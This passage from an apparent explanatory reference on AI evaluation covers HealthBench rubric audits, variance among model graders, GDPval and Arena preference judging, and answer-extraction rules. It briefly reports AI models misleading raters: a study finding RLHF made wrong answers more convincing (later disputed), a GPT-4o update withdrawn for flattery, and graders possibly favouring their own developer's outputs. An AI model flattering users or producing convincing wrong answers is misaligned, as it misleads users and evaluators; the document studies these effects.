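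A rubric can also leave out true and useful information. Some diabetes pills can cause low blood sugar, and a doctor may lower their dose when a patient starts insulin. A reply that told the woman in the earlier example to ask about this would address one of her main worries, but it would earn no points for the advice because none of the positive criteria there mentions it. Likewise, a reply loses no points for a false statement unless a negative criterion covers it, and a physician can anticipate common mistakes but not every false statement a model might produce.

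Criteria can depend on where and when they were written. In 2024 the US Preventive Services Task Force lowered its recommended starting age for regular mammograms from 50 to 40. A criterion awarding points for "from age 50" would now reward outdated advice in the United States, but in England the health service still starts inviting women at about 50. The rubric would need to specify the country, and the patient's question might need to as well.

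### Are the criteria right?

*GAPS* (2025), a paper that presents a rival benchmark, criticises HealthBench for giving no evidence for its criteria and no reasons for their weights. It argues that without these, readers can't tell whether a high-scoring reply follows authoritative guidelines. Its own benchmark generates criteria automatically from guidelines.

*Position* (2026), a paper on medical AI's neglect of treatment outcomes, partly answers the question for HealthBench Professional, a 2026 successor to HealthBench. The paper compared all 1,135 of the newer benchmark's criteria with clinical guidelines, using an AI agent and manual checks.

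| Result | Criteria |
|---|---|
| A guideline passage supports the criterion | 881 |
| The guideline doesn't cover it | 67 |
| The guideline contradicts it | 28 |
| The guideline reports no consensus or evidence | 9 |
| Not a clinical criterion | 150 |

Guidelines support 89% of the clinical criteria, or 86% after allowing for mistakes in the audit. They contradict about 3%, a much better result than in the audits of Humanity's Last Exam. The 67 criteria that the guidelines don't cover may still be sound, because guidelines leave out much of what doctors know. Support from a guideline also doesn't prove that patients who follow the advice do better. The audit tested only the criteria that physicians wrote, so it can't show what they omitted.

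*JHealthBench-L* (2026) translated part of HealthBench, adapted it for Japan and had clinicians review the result. They flagged 67 items, and about a third of the problems were already in the original criteria, including duplicates, unfinished text and contradictions. In one conversation, a 50-year-old with no family history of cancer asks which screenings to have. Two criteria worth 7 points each reward general lifestyle advice and a list of checks for other conditions, such as hearing and skin cancer, but other criteria in the same rubric penalise straying from the question.

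The Japanese reviewer rewrote both criteria. One now gives points for advising people to repeat the stool test every year if it is negative and to have a colonoscopy if it is positive, as is the practice in Japan. An American doctor might instead recommend a colonoscopy every ten years, which is also an accepted way to screen for bowel cancer but wouldn't meet that criterion. Reviewers also questioned the evidence for a criterion that deducts 7 points for suggesting cold treatment for leg cramps, but they kept it with a note.

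Some newer benchmarks tie each medical claim to its source. For *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), seven specialists at Chinese hospitals wrote the criteria, three other clinicians checked the evidence, and two more settled disputes. The wording of the criteria also matches the strength of the evidence, so "suggestive of" and "diagnostic of" are different criteria. Linking criteria to sources makes outdated criteria easier to find and replace, though the sources themselves can still be wrong.

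Critics of HealthBench mostly object to how its rubrics were written rather than to the use of rubrics. Shah, who works on MedHELM, another set of medical tests, said in Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* that physician-written criteria were "a very good way to do such evaluations". Unlike the multiple-choice medical exams they partly replaced, these criteria at least test the kind of text that patients and doctors read.

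### HealthBench Professional and current scores

OpenAI released HealthBench Professional in April 2026 to cover clinicians' work in consultations, documentation and medical research. Doctors wrote its conversations. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that about a third of the examples came from doctors who were trying to find weaknesses in the models, and that the hardest conversations appear 3.5 times as often as they otherwise would. Doctors with unlimited time and web access scored 43.7, and GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's product for clinicians scored 59.0. Because OpenAI chose so many cases that are hard for models, neither score estimates performance in an ordinary clinic.

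The new benchmark also adjusts scores for length, which addresses one of the main weaknesses of its predecessor. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for that model in September 2026, gives these length-adjusted scores:

| Model | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 58.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 52.1 |

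OpenAI ran the Claude models itself and used its own GPT-5.4 as the grader. When Anthropic's service refused a request to Fable 5.1, OpenAI used Opus 5 instead, so Fable 5.1's score partly reflects Opus 5's answers. Some graders favour models from their own developer, as o4-mini did with olympiad proofs, and these scores can't rule that out. Setup errors can also distort results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) corrected that model's HealthBench results on 22 September because of a misconfiguration. Leads of two or three points are therefore weak evidence that one model gives better medical help than another.

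### When the choice of grader hardly matters

Two 2026 studies of model graders that use rubrics appear to contradict each other. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Jhen-Ke Lin (2026) had six model configurations answer 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams. The same six then graded every answer three times. Lin also had them grade blank answers, which always received zero, and the official answers where they existed, which averaged 99% of full marks.

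Differences between the answers explained 95.6% of the variance in scores, and differences between the graders only 0.2%. The rest came from graders disagreeing about particular answers. More expensive graders gave nearly the same marks as cheaper ones. More reasoning raised one model's marks by up to 14.3% of full marks when it answered questions, but changed the average mark it gave by at most 0.6% when it graded.

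Lin then removed parts of the rubric for 12 of the questions and measured reliability, the share of score variance that reflects differences between answers rather than between graders. Reliability was 0.880 with the full rubric and 0.888 with only the official answer, so removing the detailed criteria made no measurable difference. Removing the official answer too lowered reliability to 0.628 and raised scores by 7.4% of full marks. The graders could still tell good answers from bad on a mathematics question, which they could solve themselves, but did much worse on questions where they needed the official answer.

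The official answer therefore accounted for nearly all of the effect. No person marked these answers, so the study shows only that the graders were consistent and gave sensible marks to blank and official answers. They could still make the same mistakes on all other answers. The exact percentages are also uncertain because there were only 24 questions.

### When graders differ by 219 points

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, an audit of essay scoring, Sunkavalli (2026) found large differences between graders. The main part used 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary school exam, which marks essays from 0 to 1,000. Each of twelve models graded every essay three times with the official rubric. On average, Llama 3.3 70B scored the essays 30 points above the human marks and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 189 points below, a difference of 219 points.

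As with proof graders, correlation with human marks doesn't reveal such offsets, and all 12 models had correlations between 0.47 and 0.56. Three invented essays show what this means for a pass mark if the two graders' offsets are constant:

| Essay | Human mark | Lenient grader (+30) | Strict grader (−189) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 530 | 311 |
| B | 600 | 630 | 411 |
| C | 700 | 730 | 511 |

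Both graders' marks have a correlation of 1 with the human marks, but if the pass mark is 600, the lenient grader passes two essays and the strict one passes none. A comparison of models that used one grader throughout would still rank the essays correctly. A model's reported score, such as 511 out of 1,000, would depend mostly on the grader.

Updating a grader to a new version can also change its marks. Replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6 lowered the average ENEM mark for the same essays by 133 points, or 13% of the scale. Replacing Amazon's Nova Lite with Nova 2 Lite raised it by 125 points. A school that switched versions between two years could easily mistake the difference for a change in its students' writing.

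Lin's result and Sunkavalli's can both be right because their graders had different tasks. Sixteen of Lin's 24 questions had an official answer, and a grader comparing an answer with a key has little room to be strict or lenient. ENEM essays have no key, and graders use a rubric with five parts, each marked from 0 to 200 in steps of 40. Two graders can agree that an essay is weak but still differ by 200 points if one marks every part a step lower.

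The answers also differed. Models wrote all of Lin's, including essays so similar in quality that the graders gave them nearly equal marks with or without a rubric. Students wrote the Brazilian essays, which varied much more. Lin's six graders came from two companies, while Sunkavalli's 12 came from four and included older models. The 0.2% is a share of the total variance, and that share would shrink if the answers varied more, but Lin's graders were also closer in absolute terms. Their average marks differed by at most about 3% of full marks, equivalent to 30 points on ENEM's scale.

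HealthBench falls somewhere between these two cases. Checking whether a reply recommends calling an ambulance is almost as easy as checking an answer against a key, but judging whether it hedges "appropriately" is more like marking an essay. Borgohain and Mariathas had three language models classify the consensus criteria, and by majority vote about 70% require a judgement about what is appropriate. The models agreed only moderately, so the percentage is rough.

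Inspect Evals graded new replies from several models with GPT-4o mini instead of GPT-4.1, and its results suggest that the grader affects HealthBench scores.

| Tested model | OpenAI's published score | Score with GPT-4o mini as grader |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| o1 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| o3 | 0.60 | 0.51 |

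The ranking is the same, but the gap between the best and worst models shrank from 0.44 to 0.29. A grader that makes more errors would produce this pattern. On HealthBench Hard, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.205 instead of 0.02. The grader may not be the only cause, because four of the six models answered only 250 of the 5,000 conversations, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was a newer version than the one OpenAI had tested. Regrading the same replies with both graders would show how much of the change came from the grader.

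### Why repeated grades become stable but not accurate

A natural response to an unreliable grader is to run it several times and average the marks. This removes only the part of the error that changes from run to run. For one essay, a grader's mark can be written as

mark = q + b + e

where q is the mark that people would give, b is the grader's consistent error on that essay, and e is a random error that averages zero. The average of n marks is q + b plus a random error whose typical size is that of e divided by √n. As n grows, the average settles on q + b, not on q.

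In the ENEM audit, the typical random error was about 43 points. Averaging three repeats reduces it to 25, and averaging ten reduces it to 14. However many repeats are averaged, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still marks essays 189 points too low on average and makes consistent mistakes about particular essays. With three repeats, its typical difference from the human mark was 243 points. If its random error was about average for the 12 models, infinitely many repeats would reduce that difference only to about 242.

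Three of the 12 graders needed two repeats to reach a common threshold for reliability, and the other nine needed one. Accuracy was much harder. Two trained people marked each of four sets of American school essays, and the best model came closer to the human marks than the second person did on only one set.

Averaging several graders helps if their errors tend to cancel out. Eleven of Sunkavalli's 12 graders were stricter than the human markers, so the average of all 12 would still be about 88 points too low. Rao and Callison-Burch found a similar problem in the nine sets of graded texts they tested, which included HealthBench. When one of their classifiers was most confidently wrong, 96% of the language models' verdicts made the same mistake, compared with about 50% if the errors had been independent.

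Comparing a grader with human marks works better. Sunkavalli used 100 essays with human marks to estimate the average difference between each grader's marks and the human ones, then subtracted that difference from the grader's other marks. This lowered the typical error across the 12 graders from 191 points to 160. Most of the error remained because subtracting the same amount from every mark can't fix a grader's mistakes about individual essays.

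The effect on pass-or-fail decisions was larger. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of the essays in the sample passed on their human marks but failed on Nova Lite's original marks. The correction cut this to 10%, but another 16% now passed despite failing on their human marks, so about a quarter of the decisions still disagreed with the human marks. Those marks came from online practice platforms that published one set per essay, with no record of who gave them.

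The correction also has to be repeated when the grader changes. In Sunkavalli's tests, grading the same 20 essays with the old and new versions was usually enough to detect four of the five shifts between versions. Detecting the smallest shift, 19 points between two versions of Claude Opus, took about 100 essays.

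## GDPval and Arena: human preference as the standard

For HealthBench, physicians wrote down in advance what a good reply should contain. GDPval and Arena skip that step and have people choose the better of two pieces of work. The judges are professionals for GDPval and anyone who visits the website for Arena. Neither benchmark has an answer key, so both suit work that has no single right version. But a false statement lowers a model's score only if the judge notices it and cares.

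### How professionals compare work in GDPval

OpenAI released GDPval in 2025 to test models on the kind of work people are paid to do. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations across nine large sectors of the US economy. Professionals averaging 14 years of experience based the tasks on their own work, and a typical task takes an expert about seven hours. Each task has a request, often some reference files, and a deliverable, which is the finished work the professional produced.

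Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* reproduces one task in which an audio technician must produce a one-page plan of a touring band's stage. Some of the requirements are factual. The drummer's loudspeaker must stand at about the ten o'clock position, and the speakers must be numbered anticlockwise from stage right. Others, such as clear icons and a professional-looking page, are matters of taste. A grader has to combine all of this into one preference, and two experts who notice the same misnumbered speaker may disagree about how much it matters.

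For the 220 public tasks, OpenAI had other experts from the same occupation rank unlabelled deliverables, some by models and one by a human professional. Each model attempted each task three times and three experts judged each attempt, giving nine comparisons per task. A comparison took more than an hour on average. OpenAI removed the models' names from the files but did not change the style, so graders may sometimes have guessed where a deliverable came from. For example, OpenAI's models used many em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally called itself Grok.

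Patwardhan and colleagues scored agreement between two graders as 1 if they gave the same verdict, 0.5 if only one of them called a tie, and 0 if one preferred the model's work and the other the human's. Agreement averaged 70.8% between two experts and 65.7% between experts and an automated grader built on GPT-5.

The automated grader agrees with experts almost as often as experts agree with each other, but much of that agreement could occur by chance. Suppose graders prefer the model's work in 30% of comparisons, prefer the human's in 55% and call the other 15% ties. Two graders who chose at random in those proportions would agree about 54% of the time. Agreement between experts would then be about 17 points above chance, and the automated grader's agreement with them about 11 points above, or only about 70% as much. The automated grader also agreed less with experts on the work of OpenAI's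 stronger models, perhaps because it rates output like its own more highly. OpenAI still recommends human experts for grading.

### What the experts rewarded

Claude Opus 4.1 came first on GDPval in 2025, with 47.6% of its deliverables rated better than or as good as the human's. GPT-5 had a win rate of 39%. Patwardhan and colleagues report that Claude excelled at appearance, such as formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 excelled at following instructions and calculating correctly. The more accurate model therefore ranked lower. That may be fair for a slide deck, but a reader who took the ranking as a measure of accuracy would have picked the wrong model.

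GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors. More than half of the PDFs it produced contained stray black squares. A longer prompt, with instructions to check its work and look at each page as an image, eliminated the squares and raised its win rate by five percentage points. Since the instructions also included checking for correctness, the gain may not be due entirely to better appearance.

To find out how bad the losses were, OpenAI showed them to other experts. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", with roughly 3% in the worst category, which included wrong diagnoses and advice to commit fraud. In 23%, the new expert thought the model's work was better than the human's. Most of the remaining ratings described work that was usable but weaker than the human's. So a loss on GDPval often does not mean the work was wrong, much as maintainers rejected some SWE-bench patches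 that fixed the bug. Because OpenAI rechecked only losses, a well-presented report with a dangerous mistake that the first grader missed would have counted as a win and not been reviewed again.

### GDPval scores in 2026

By April 2026 the leading models were winning or tying most comparisons. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) gives these results:

| Model | Wins or ties (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9 |
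| GPT-5.4 | 83.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3 |

GPT-5.5 won or tied 84.9% of its GDPval comparisons, and the human's version won the other 15.1%. Counting ties as wins raises the score. If GPT-5.5 had won 55% and tied 29.9%, for example, counting each tie as half a win would give about 70%. GPT-5.5 Pro, the more expensive version, scored slightly lower, at 82.3%. OpenAI later reported no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, according to an October 2026 report by EconoTimes.

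If GDPval measures useful work, business use of a model should grow most in the kinds of work where its score has risen most. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) reports such a link. Across 19 business departments, the correlation between the gain on GDPval and the growth in use was 0.34, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026). That correlation explains about 12% of the variation in growth between departments. With only 19 departments, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.14 to 0.69, so the link might not exist.

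### How Arena turns votes into ratings

Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and LMArena, is a website where the public compares models. A visitor types a prompt and receives replies from two models whose names are hidden. The visitor votes for one reply or a tie, then learns which model wrote each. Visitors choose their own prompts, so the test keeps getting new questions and companies have no answer key to memorise.

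Each model gets a rating, R, and the difference between two ratings gives the chance that one beats the other:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

The software calculates the ratings that best fit all the votes. If model A leads model B by 50 points, its chance of winning a vote is 1/(1 + 10^(−50/400)), or about 57%. Model B would still win about 43 of every 100 votes, and it would take almost 200 direct votes between the two to distinguish the lead from luck.

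Artificial Analysis rates models on GDPval's tasks in the same way. In its *Opus 4.6 Takes Lead in Agentic Real-World Knowledge Tasks* (2026), a lead of nearly 150 points corresponds to winning about 70% of the time. In late November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 1866 points, ahead of Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1857. Under the formula, a model with a nine-point lead wins 51% of comparisons. Each rating has a margin of error of about 25 points either way, so the two models are effectively tied.

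Ratings of this kind are relative, so adding 100 points to every model would change none of the predicted wins. A model can lead because its answers are right or because its rivals' answers are worse. Voters can even prefer the less accurate model. Suppose model A is right 90% of the time and model B 80%, but B writes longer replies. Voters can tell which reply is right on only one prompt in five. Whenever they can't, or when both replies are right or both wrong, they choose B's longer reply 57% of the time. Model A would then win only 44% of the votes and be rated about 39 points below B, although it makes half as many mistakes.

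Real voters seem to do better than that on some comparisons. For *Chatbot Arena* (2024), Chiang, Zheng and colleagues had experts recheck samples of votes comparing GPT-4 Turbo with two weaker models. Voters agreed with the experts 72–83% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 79–90% of the time. But those models were unevenly matched, whereas two leading models usually both give plausible replies that may differ only in a small detail, such as one wrong date.

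### What voters reward

In 2024 Arena's researchers tested how much of the ranking came from style. They added terms to the formula for differences in length and in formatting, such as headings, lists and bold type:

log-odds that A wins = (difference in strength) + (effect of style × difference in style)

Suppose models A and B are equally strong, but A wins 57% of the votes because its replies are longer. The original formula gives A a 50-point lead. If other pairs of models show the same pattern, the extended formula attributes A's advantage to length and rates the two models equally.

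Length had by far the largest effect of the features tested. After the correction, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose to a tie for first. Arena later made the corrected ranking its default.

The correction can remove too much or too little. A long reply may win because it contains a necessary warning, and the correction can't distinguish that from padding. It also can't adjust for anything it doesn't measure, such as flattery or a confident tone. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo studied tone in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2024) by having models write more and less assertive versions of their answers. Annotators found fewer factual errors in the assertive versions than they contained.

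Citations can mislead voters in the same way. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 votes on models that search the web. Voters preferred replies with more citations, even when the cited page did not support the claim. Few people open the links before voting, so citations make a reply seem careful whether or not it is.

Developers can also tune a model to appeal to the voters. In April 2025 Meta advertised a high Arena rank for Llama 4 Maverick, but the rank had been earned by an experimental version optimised for conversation. The public version ranked much lower. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) cites a later interview in which Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, admitted that the results were "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

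### Approval against correctness

The most direct way to test approval as a standard is to have people rate answers whose correctness is already known. Wen, Zhong and colleagues did this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. The researchers gave people three to ten minutes to judge answers to questions about long texts and solutions to programming problems, from models before and after this training.

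The training made the answers more convincing but no more correct. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programming problems. If half of a model's answers are wrong, a 24-point rise adds 12 points to its overall approval rate without any more correct answers.

In 2025 Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code behind this finding and attributed much of the result to bugs that made the training unrealistic and easy to exploit. After correcting one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claim. It is therefore uncertain how readily ordinary training on approval teaches a model to mislead. The observation that hurried raters accept many wrong answers doesn't depend on the training.

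OpenAI had a similar problem with a released model in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too flattering. OpenAI later explained that users who tried the update before release had seemed to like it, while some of its expert testers had felt that something was slightly off.

Ratings can also depend on what people believe about a model before they use it. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had 162 people each work with one of six models on three tasks: recreating an image, writing a message to an employer and inventing funny acronyms. Beforehand, each person saw a page that described the model accurately, as better than it was, or as worse than it was. Someone using GPT-3.5 might be told it was GPT-5.

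Before starting, people who expected a better model than they got rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average, while those who expected a worse one rated it at 4.79. The gap narrowed after they used the model but did not close. GPT-5 scored the finished work against a rubric, and these scores depended on which model people had used, not on how it had been described. How much people changed their opinion of the model was related to whether it had met their expectations and how confident they felt working with it. The size of the change had no detectable link to the quality of their work, though with 162 participants the study could have missed a modest effect.

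Morabito and colleagues' experiment does not support extending this conclusion to the votes behind public leaderboards, as they do. Their participants saw a name and a description and rated one model, whereas Arena's voters compare two replies without knowing which models wrote them. The result applies much better to satisfaction surveys, product reviews and the ratings a company collects from its own customers.

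### When a majority is right

A common response to unreliable raters is to ask several and take the majority. If three raters judge independently and each is right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

The first term covers the cases in which all three are right, and the second those in which exactly two are. With p = 0.7, this is 0.343 + 0.441, or about 78%. With p = 0.4, it is 0.064 + 0.288, or about 35%. Voting helps raters who are usually right and harms those who are usually wrong, and larger panels strengthen both effects:

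| Each rater is right | Majority of 3 is right | Majority of 11 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 78% | 92% |
| 40% | 35% | 25% |

Even when raters' average accuracy is above 50%, adding more raters may barely help, because the average can include questions that most raters get wrong. Suppose each rater is right 95% of the time on half of the questions and 45% of the time on the other half, where a plausible wrong answer misleads them, for an average of 70%. A majority of three raters is right 99% of the time on the easy half but only 43% on the misleading half, or 71% overall. A panel of 11 would do slightly worse on the misleading half, though it would seem more authoritative.

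Raters who tend to make the same mistakes provide less evidence than an equal number who err independently, as was true of the models that answered MMLU. Agreement matches the truth best when raters have enough time and knowledge to be right more often than not on each kind of question, and when they judge separately. GDPval's experts come closer to meeting these conditions than Arena's voters, but each comparison takes them an hour.

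### Where judgement may be all there is

For some questions, it is unclear whether there is any fact for the majority to be right about, but benchmark makers have given many such questions a single correct label. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) had 117 people answer 30 items from each of nine benchmarks of social and common-sense reasoning. On average, people's answers matched the benchmark's label 69.7% of the time. Agreement was 88% for simple ethical questions, 72% for moral permissibility and 73% for dark humour.

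People's ratings of remarks labelled supportive or unsupportive matched the label only 45% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. The benchmark labels one remark, "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art," as unsupportive. People gave it an average of 69 on a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 means definitely supportive, but their ratings varied widely.

This set had only about 300 responses, so the difference between 45% and 50% may be chance. Either way, a label that people match no more often than a coin flip would is useless as a record of what people think. A model that scored 100% would disagree with most of the participants on many items. The original labellers may have seen something that the participants missed, or had the rest of the conversation in mind, but a model given only the remark can't be expected to account for that.

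The same study includes items that participants could get wrong. Some ask what a character in a story believes after someone has moved an object without the character seeing. If the story is clear, the question has a right answer, and participants who disagree with the label may be mistaken.

### Is ground truth a social construct?

Some scholars doubt that labels ever record facts independent of the people who assign them. In *Discipline and Label*, Smart, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that ground truth is "essentially a construct of human consensus". If so, the important question is who decides what the categories mean. In their account, developers and experts at a few companies do, and they pass the definitions to annotators, many of them in poorer countries, who can seldom object.

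Branford and Kraft add that people can lose sight of how a label was made once enough of them use it. Their example is Perspective API, a program that scores how toxic a text is. A widely used benchmark relies on it to grade models' output, and researchers came to accept its scores as the standard for toxicity despite known biases. A developer who lowers a model's score may have made the model less toxic, or may only have moved its output closer to what the program scores as polite.

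The opposite view is that labels estimate something real. When a radiologist labels a scan as a tumour case, a biopsy can show that the label is wrong, even if ten radiologists agreed on it. On this view, disagreement among raters is noise, and better raters or more of them will reduce it.

Each view fits some items and fails on others. Smart and colleagues are persuasive about toxicity, humour and supportiveness, where the categories depend on people and differ between groups, but their view goes too far as a claim about all labels. Raters can be wrong even about a fact that people created. Kazakhstan's capital is Astana only because its government made it so, but the invented panel that approved "Almaty" at the start of this reference was still wrong. People also choose the questions for an arithmetic test, and that choice can be biased without changing the correct answers.

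### One rater at a time

In *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021) say that how to score a model depends on whether each item has an objective answer and whether all mistakes do equal harm. If there is no objective answer, they recommend scoring the model against each rater separately and averaging the scores, instead of scoring it against the majority. They recommend the same when there is an objective answer but mistakes on obvious items are worse than mistakes on borderline ones.

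Suppose 90% of raters call one remark supportive and 60% say the same of another. Two models each match the majority on one remark:

| | Verdict on remark 1 (90% say supportive) | Verdict on remark 2 (60% say supportive) | Score against the majority | Average score against single raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | supportive | unsupportive | 50% | 65% |
| Model Y | unsupportive | supportive | 50% | 35% |

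Scoring against the majority label rates the two models equally, even though model X disagreed with a bare majority of raters on a borderline remark and model Y disagreed with nearly all of them on a clear one. Scoring against individual raters distinguishes these errors because it takes into account the size of each majority.

It also changes what counts as a good score. No model could do better than 75% on these two remarks, and another person drawn from the same population would average 67%, so model X's 65% is close to what one person would score. Resnick and colleagues turn this comparison into a measure called rater equivalence, the smallest number of people whose combined judgement does as well as the model.

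Where an objective answer exists and all mistakes are equally bad, Resnick and colleagues instead advise comparing the model's answers with the truth, as established by a biopsy or an investigation, for at least a sample of items. They prove that if the truth is unavailable, no method of using human labels is guaranteed to give the right score, and that a panel of three can even reverse a ranking that a single rater gets right.

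They give the example of labels that are 90% accurate. A model that is always right would score only 90% against these labels, because it loses points wherever a label is wrong, as it does with MMLU's wrong keys. A model that is right only 80% of the time would get the same score if it repeated every mistake in the labels and made an equal number of its own. To tell the two apart, we need to know whether the model and the raters make the same mistakes, as well as how accurate the labels are.

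Resnick and colleagues consider such cases uncommon, but much of Humanity's Last Exam fits the description fairly well. Most of its disputed questions have a factual answer, every question counts equally toward the score, and experts' opinions are often the only check available.

### How pooled labels flatter model graders

The choice between single raters and a pooled label also affects how good a model grader looks. Researchers often combine several people's ratings into one label, measure how closely the grader matches it, and compare the result with how closely the people match one another. This gives the grader an easier target, because pooling averages out some of the individual raters' errors, while each person is compared with another person whose errors remain.

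Suppose, as before, that three raters and a model grader are each right 70% of the time, independently, on yes-or-no questions. Two raters agree with each other 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. The majority of the three raters is right 78.4% of the time, so the grader agrees with it 0.7 × 0.784 + 0.3 × 0.216 = 61% of the time. This three-point advantage makes the grader look better than a human rater, although the two are equally accurate.

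He, Shan and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, using three collections of ratings from software engineering. People had rated code summaries, messages describing code changes, and the readability of code. In the main comparison, the researchers left out each human rater in turn and measured how well that person matched the pooled label of the others, which gave the person the same kind of target as the model grader. In all three collections, the best model grader from the original study scored below this human baseline overall.

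Model graders had seemed to beat people on the items that people disputed most. That comparison has a second flaw. Researchers select those items because the human raters disagreed on them, which guarantees low agreement among those raters. The selection does not put a grader who played no part in it at the same disadvantage. He and colleagues checked this by putting a human in the grader's place. On disputed code summaries, the human showed the same apparent advantage that GPT-4 Turbo had shown in judging whether the content was adequate.

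Raters often disagreed. When six raters scored how well the programmers' messages described the change, all six gave the same score to only 8.5% of the messages, and on nearly half the scores were at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Nine computer science students who rated the readability of code agreed only slightly more than chance, at 0.23 on a scale much like kappa. The newer graders, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, did not consistently match the human ratings better than the older models did.

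## What happens when the same answers are graded in different ways

Researchers can isolate the effect of grading by saving a model's answers and grading them in more than one way. Hasan and Lwowski (2026) did this in *Same Outputs, Different Scores* for eight benchmarks that ask questions about images. They ran five open models, each small enough for a single consumer graphics card, and changed only what the scoring program does when it can't find an answer in the reply. On one benchmark, changing that rule moved one model's accuracy by 22 percentage points.

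### When the program can't find an answer

When a program that scores multiple-choice answers finds no option letter in the reply, a fallback rule decides the mark, and these rules differ widely between benchmarks. MMAD, a test of spotting defects in industrial products, has a yes-or-no question on whether a part is defective. The correct answer in the key is "Yes", but one model replied, "The object is a nail."

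| Fallback rule | Mark for "The object is a nail." |
|---|---|
| Pick the option with the most similar spelling | correct |
| Pick an option at random | correct half the time |
| Always pick "yes" | correct |
| Count the reply as wrong | incorrect |

MMAD uses the spelling rule. It measures similarity as twice the number of matching characters divided by the total length of the two texts. The 21-character reply shares an "e" and a later "s" with "Yes", so "Yes" scores 4/24, or 0.17. The reply shares only an "o" with "No", which scores 2/23, or 0.09. Because the program sets no minimum score, it counts the reply as "Yes" and gives the model a point, even though the model didn't answer the question.

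Under this rule, Pixtral-12B scored 65.6% and Llama-3.2-11B scored 74.1%. When Hasan and Lwowski counted unreadable replies as wrong instead, the same replies scored 44.4% and 52.2%. The prompt asked for a letter, but Pixtral failed to give one on 29% of the questions and Llama on 37%. The other three models always gave a clean letter, and their scores didn't change.

Neither rule is accurate. Readers who couldn't see the key checked 110 of the replies without a clean letter and found that the model had chosen an option in only 23% of them, while the spelling rule marked 72% correct. The strict rule marked 17% wrong even though the model had given the right answer in words, such as "No." If these replies are typical, crediting the right answers given in words would add about six points to the two models' strict scores, whereas the spelling rule adds 21 or 22.

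The spelling rule can also lower scores. The grading program for PMC-VQA, a set of questions about medical images, applies a similar rule to every reply, even when it has already found a clear answer. This lowered Llama's score by 19 points, mostly because the program replaced correct answers with other options.

A small mismatch in format can lower a score even more. The ScienceQA grading program accepts "The answer is B." but not "The answer is (B)." Llama usually included the brackets. Accepting both forms raised its score from 44.8% to 74.3% and moved it from last to fourth among the five models.

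A model can follow the answer format and still lose points because of how the scoring program extracts its answer. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking repeats the list of options in its reasoning before it answers, so the first letter in its reply may not be its answer. The MMAD benchmark comes with thirteen versions of its scoring program, of which eleven use the last letter in the reply and two use the first. The same replies score 78.4% when the last letter is used and 68.9% when the first is used.

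Changing only the fallback rule did not robustly change the ranking. Hasan and Lwowski recommend that benchmarks report how often the fallback applies and give scores under at least two rules. Both would take little effort, and the first would have revealed the problem on MMAD immediately.

In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) found even larger effects in cybersecurity benchmarks. The model Primus-Merged scored 0.3% when its whole reply had to match the answer key and 80.0% when only the beginning had to match. On another test, the grading program could read only two of Gemma-4's 1,000 replies, and both were correct. Leaving out the unreadable replies gives a score of 100%, and counting them as wrong gives 0.2%. Neither score is a very informative measure of the model, which scored 70.9% when Berriche and colleagues ran it again with a standard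 prompt and a better way of reading answers.

### Two leaderboards from the past

Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, had a similar dispute in 2023. Users noticed that Meta's LLaMA had a much lower MMLU score on the company's leaderboard than in Meta's paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the gap to differences among three programs that were all meant to run MMLU.

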